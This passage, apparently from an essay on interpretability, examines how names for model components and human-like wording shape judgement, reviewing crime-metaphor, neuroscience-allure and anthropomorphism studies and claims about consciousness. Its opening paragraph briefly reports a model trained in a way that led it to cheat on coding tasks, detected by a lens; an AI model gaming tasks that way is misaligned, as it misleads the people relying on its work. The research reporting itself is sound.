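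Elsewhere the researchers made the necessary comparison with an unaltered model. In a model that colleagues had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared at the start of replies to ordinary requests. The unaltered model showed almost none. Nanda still expects many false positives in practice and recommends the lens mainly for suggesting explanations to check with other methods.

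The word "damn" shows how a tentative interpretation can be stated more firmly when other writers repeat it. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think of something, the lens listed "damn" in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the same model before it was trained as an assistant. They tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, the model's assessment of its own thinking, but add that the word might be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. Claude failed to suppress the thought in nearly every trial, so there were almost no successes to show whether "damn" disappeared when it succeeded. Dehaene and Naccache nevertheless discuss the word under error monitoring and say it emerges after the model fails to comply.

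The largest inference is to consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache write that Anthropic's researchers "swap conscious contents" when they exchange one J-lens vector for another. In their theory, being conscious of something consists of its entry into the workspace. Their description therefore follows only if the J-space is a workspace in the relevant sense, which is the question under discussion. They also think consciousness comes in degrees and that, by a functional standard, Claude has many of its ingredients.

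Butlin and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion. They regard the study as the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from research of this kind, but they only modestly raise their estimate of how likely the models are to be phenomenally conscious. Scientists developed global workspace theory to explain why people are conscious of some things and not others, so it may omit conditions that every human brain meets and a computer doesn't, such as being made of living cells.

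When the researchers ablated part of the J-space and asked Claude to describe its stream of consciousness, it still wrote fluently, but in a flat, mechanical style with much less emotional language. The same change occurred when the model described a person waiting by the phone for bad news, whose feelings it could only have imagined. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the ablation removed an experience, though a reader who already thinks of the J-space as the seat of consciousness might conclude that it did.

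## Experiments on whether a name changes a reader's judgement

The survey that sorted attention heads by stages of human thought also described a well-known circuit in the wrong order, and its scheme may have caused the mistake. A case history can't show whether it did, because the same people chose the words and drew the conclusions, and either could have led to the other. Researchers can test the effect of wording by writing two versions of a text that differ only in wording, giving each to a random half of the readers and comparing their judgements. Psychologists have done this with metaphors for crime, references to the brain and, more recently, descriptions of AI.

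### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. One version described crime as a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking" in every neighbourhood, and the other as a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The crime figures were identical. When the researchers asked what Addison should do, 74% of the answers from the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% from the virus group. The rest favoured social reforms, such as better schools.

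The researchers had predicted the direction of this effect by asking 28 other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus. Respondents wanted to hunt the beast and kill or cage it, and to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading.

In four more experiments, with people they recruited online, the two groups saw texts that differed by a single word.

| Task | Answers counted | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
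|---|---|---|---|
| Read the original report, propose a remedy | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| Read a report with the word in its first sentence, propose a remedy | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Give a synonym for the word, read a report without it, propose a remedy | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| Read a report with the word in its first sentence, choose an issue to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| Read a report with the word in its last sentence, choose an issue to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |

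The synonym task was a control for whether the word "beast" simply made people think of cages. If it did, giving a synonym for "beast" should have worked as well as the metaphor, but it had no effect. For the word to have an effect, the report had to describe crime as a beast at the start of the text.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky think an early metaphor affects how people interpret whatever they read next. In a 2024 review of such research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, including Thibodeau, illustrate the process with a story in which Isabel orders a burger at a restaurant. Though the story doesn't mention a menu, readers assume she looked at one. They don't assume this if she orders the burger at a friend's barbecue. Similarly, a reader who first learns that a few experts form a "standing committee" might assume the members confer, and interpret the routing weights accordingly. If position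 matters, "global workspace" may influence readers more in a paper's title than in the discussion at the end.

Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most chose the crime figures. The researchers concluded that metaphors influence people without their noticing. But if the choice of metaphor changed about 18 answers in every 100, most of the students may have been right about what influenced them.

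### A failed replication and a reply

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, let people choose from a list of remedies and again found an effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four follow-up experiments on this version, one with 253 people in the Netherlands and three with 259, 252 and 1,026 people in the United States. They added a neutral report that began "Crime is a problem". They also left out phrases that might reinforce either metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened", from some versions of the report.

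Participants ranked five remedies, and Steen and colleagues counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, the average was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". None of the four experiments showed a significant effect of the metaphor, with or without the reinforcing phrases. The first three had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, so the researchers ran the fourth.

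Reading any version of the report seemed to make people favour enforcement more. In the second experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards. But the earlier question was about crime in the country's top ten cities and the later one was about Addison, which may explain some of the rise.

In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that the disagreement came from a single remedy, which combined neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated it 59 on average in 2011, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014. The researchers therefore reclassified it as reform and pooled part of Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own, giving 876 people in all. Their published counts show how much the result depends on this reclassification.

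| Treatment of neighbourhood watch | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as enforcement | 54% | 61% |
| Counted as reform | 34% | 30% |
| Left out | 43% | 43% |

Under the old classification, the metaphor seems to have the opposite of the predicted effect. Under the new one, it has the predicted effect, and it makes no difference among people who chose any of the other four remedies. The virus group chose neighbourhood watch more often, by 32% to 20%, so the word probably had some effect, but whether it was the predicted one depends on what people thought a neighbourhood watch was for.

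Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran a cleaner test, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and reforms to education. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. They report a p-value of 0.039, but that comes from a test of whether more than half of all the choices matched the metaphor. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.08, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the metaphor had no effect.

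Even if the gap is real, it is less than half the size of the original one. The 2011 study also claimed that a metaphor could matter more than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. In the 2015 experiment, the parties differed by 22 percentage points and the metaphor groups by fewer than 8.

Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, repeated the original task with 115 German-speaking students and graduates. The beast groups proposed enforcement more often, with a p-value of 0.034 on a test for a difference in the predicted direction only. That analysis left out the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When those answers were included, as in the original study, the difference was no longer significant. Christmann and Göhring call this a successful replication, which seems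 to overstate the result.

A single word can probably change some lay readers' judgements, but the later studies suggest the effect is small and doesn't appear in every version of the task.

### Explanations that mention the brain

Interpretability researchers have to judge whether explanations are good. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience affects this judgement. They gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. According to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, good explanations gave a mechanism and bad ones only restated the finding. Some of each kind also included neuroscience that added nothing to the reader's understanding. The researchers tested 81 novices, as well as students taking a neuroscience course and experts in the field.

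The novices and the students both found explanations more satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience, especially when the explanations were bad. The students' university course evidently did not prevent this. The experts did not find the explanations more satisfying, and they thought the neuroscience made good ones worse.

The experts' result suggests that specialists can disregard an impressive word that explains nothing, but these specialists knew the field the words came from. An interpretability researcher knows how a transformer works, but may know no more than a student about the brain's language network or global workspace theory. Such a researcher could easily notice a false statement about an attention head without knowing what naming the head after a brain area implies about its properties.

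*Idea Technology and Ideology* describes further experiments by Weisberg's group. When people compared a good explanation with a bad one, they usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Any reference to the brain had this effect, even without technical terms. Length is a possible confound, because people also prefer longer explanations and adding neuroscience makes an explanation longer. The group found that length and neuroscience each raised the ratings.

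Pictures of brains turned out to matter much less. In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that readers rated an article's reasoning more highly when it came with a brain image. Robert Michael and colleagues repeated the test in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and concluded in 2013 that the image had little or no influence. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* reports that brain language had only a modest effect on whether people attributed free will to someone with an addiction.

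A name might also make an explanation more satisfying even if it suggests nothing about brains or people. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites work by Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, who found that people prefer explanations that add an empty label for the thing being explained. McDermott's renaming test removes a word's associations, but "the G0034 heads did it" might still sound more like an explanation than a plain list of the heads.

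### Human-like descriptions of AI

Researchers who study automated decisions have described similar systems to participants as "a computer program", "a well-trained algorithm" or a computer "capable of artificial intelligence". Markus Langer and colleagues compared such terms in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) and found that the choice affected lay people's views of a system, including how complex it seemed and how much they trusted it. Two studies of trust in machines could therefore disagree only because they used different words.

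Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of human-like wording in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited 900 people in the United States and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages of news and explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems. The researchers edited the articles on each topic into two versions. In the articles about language models, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

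Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. Their answers gave 13 measures.

The researchers analysed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 4 in favour of no effect means the data are four times as likely if the wording makes no difference as under the alternative hypothesis. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. For the two subjects together, the results favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, they favoured no effect on seven measures, were inconclusive on five, and gave weak evidence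 of an effect on one, which measured opinions about whether AI will match human teachers.

Hou and colleagues also checked whether a single session could change people's answers at all, since otherwise a failure to find an effect would mean little. They had another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. These people came to see AI's effect on society as less positive (Bayes factor about 147,000) and became less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor 37).

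The social question is the better check, because participants answered the same one both times. The questions about safety testing changed between the two surveys, and everyone got them in the same order, so harder questions in the second survey could explain some of the drop in confidence. The other 11 measures showed no clear change even after the alarming articles, so the survey may not have been sensitive enough to detect an effect of wording on them.

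Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading. The researchers report strong evidence that people used more human-like language after the articles about risk, but the Bayes factor they give is 2.671, and elsewhere they call a factor of 2.893 weak.

Hou and colleagues mention two earlier studies in which human-like or trust-related wording had no overall effect on judgements of AI products, but *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that presentation can change people's beliefs about a model's mind. These results are compatible, because a person can attribute more mental capacities to a model without changing their view of safety tests or teachers' jobs. Calling a model a companion also describes its use, which is a bigger change than replacing "think" with a neutral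 phrase.

Hou and colleagues did not ask participants how the systems in the articles work. A name such as "standing committee" would be more likely to affect answers to a question like "Do the experts exchange information before they produce an output?" The participants had also probably read for years about machines that "think" and "learn", so a few neutral pages might not undo those associations. Most people who read about a committee of experts have no earlier idea of what those experts do, so the name could influence them more.

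### Human-like words in research papers

Other researchers have measured how common such language is in scientific writing. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, hide the name of a system in a sentence and have a language model predict what belongs in the gap. The score is

log(P_human / P_non-human)

where P_human is the probability of pronouns such as "he" and "she", and P_non-human is the probability of "it". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sentence is "The model refuses to answer", and that the human pronouns get a probability of 0.6 and "it" gets 0.2. The score is log 3, or about 1.1, and any score above zero means that the sentence treats the system more like a person than a thing.

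Cheng and colleagues found that anthropomorphic language rose steadily over 15 years of research papers and was most common in papers about language models. News headlines had more of it than the papers they reported on.

Ibrahim and Cheng extended the measurement in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025). They counted an abstract as human-like if at least one sentence scored above zero. The proportion of such abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers that mentioned large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. Longer abstracts could explain some of the rise, since one sentence is enough for an abstract to count.

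These counts measure how researchers write, not what they conclude. Language models began to answer questions and refuse requests during the same period, so a sentence that reports a refusal may get a high score even if its author does not think the model is like a person. An author may also choose a human word because the evidence has already convinced her that it fits.

The method would also miss many of the names used for network components, because writers refer to a brain area or a committee as "it". "The language network responds to sentences" would probably score below zero, although calling a component "the language network" is a large claim about the model.

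Ibrahim and Cheng make a separate argument that five human-centred assumptions narrow research on language models. Two of these are that a model has to reason in ordinary language and that tests designed for people are a good way to evaluate it. They cite work that doesn't rely on these assumptions, which shows that researchers have other options, but not that human-like words kept anyone from seeing them. Researchers may use human tests, for example, because the tests already exist and come with human scores for comparison.

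### From lay readers to interpretability researchers

The people in the metaphor and AI experiments were mostly students or members of the public. Interpretability researchers should be less easily influenced in some ways. They know that an attention head multiplies lists of numbers, they can read the methods section, and many can run the model themselves. Readers of the Addison report had hardly any other information about the city, so a single word could influence them more.

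But researchers see the same names for years, while the longest of these experiments exposed people to the wording for less than an hour. Researchers also use names to decide what to test next, and the word "beast" affected which issues people wanted to investigate as well as which remedies they proposed. For example, a researcher who thinks of certain experts as a committee might look for the members those experts direct before checking whether the question format explains the pattern.

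Experts who say they use such words only as shorthand may not be able to tell whether the words influence them. In the pooled data from 2014, readers who couldn't remember whether crime had been described as a beast or a virus were influenced about as much as those who could. The neuroscientists' results in Weisberg's study are evidence against this possibility, at least for words from a reader's own field.

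A direct test would give interpretability researchers the same results under different names. One group would read that a "standing committee" receives most of the routing weight in a layer, and another that experts 3, 17 and 40 do. Both groups would then predict the effect of masking those experts, say whether the experts exchange information, and choose the next control to run. The last two questions are the most useful, because the routing weights don't show whether the experts exchange information, and a good control doesn't depend on the name.

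The main difficulty would be finding enough participants. The experiment would need about 106 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between 74% and 56%. For a gap like the later one, between 61.0% and 53.4%, it would need about 660 in each, which may be more interpretability researchers than anyone could recruit. It would need fewer people if each one were given a dozen short results, half with named components and half with numbered ones, because each person's answers about the two kinds could then be compared.
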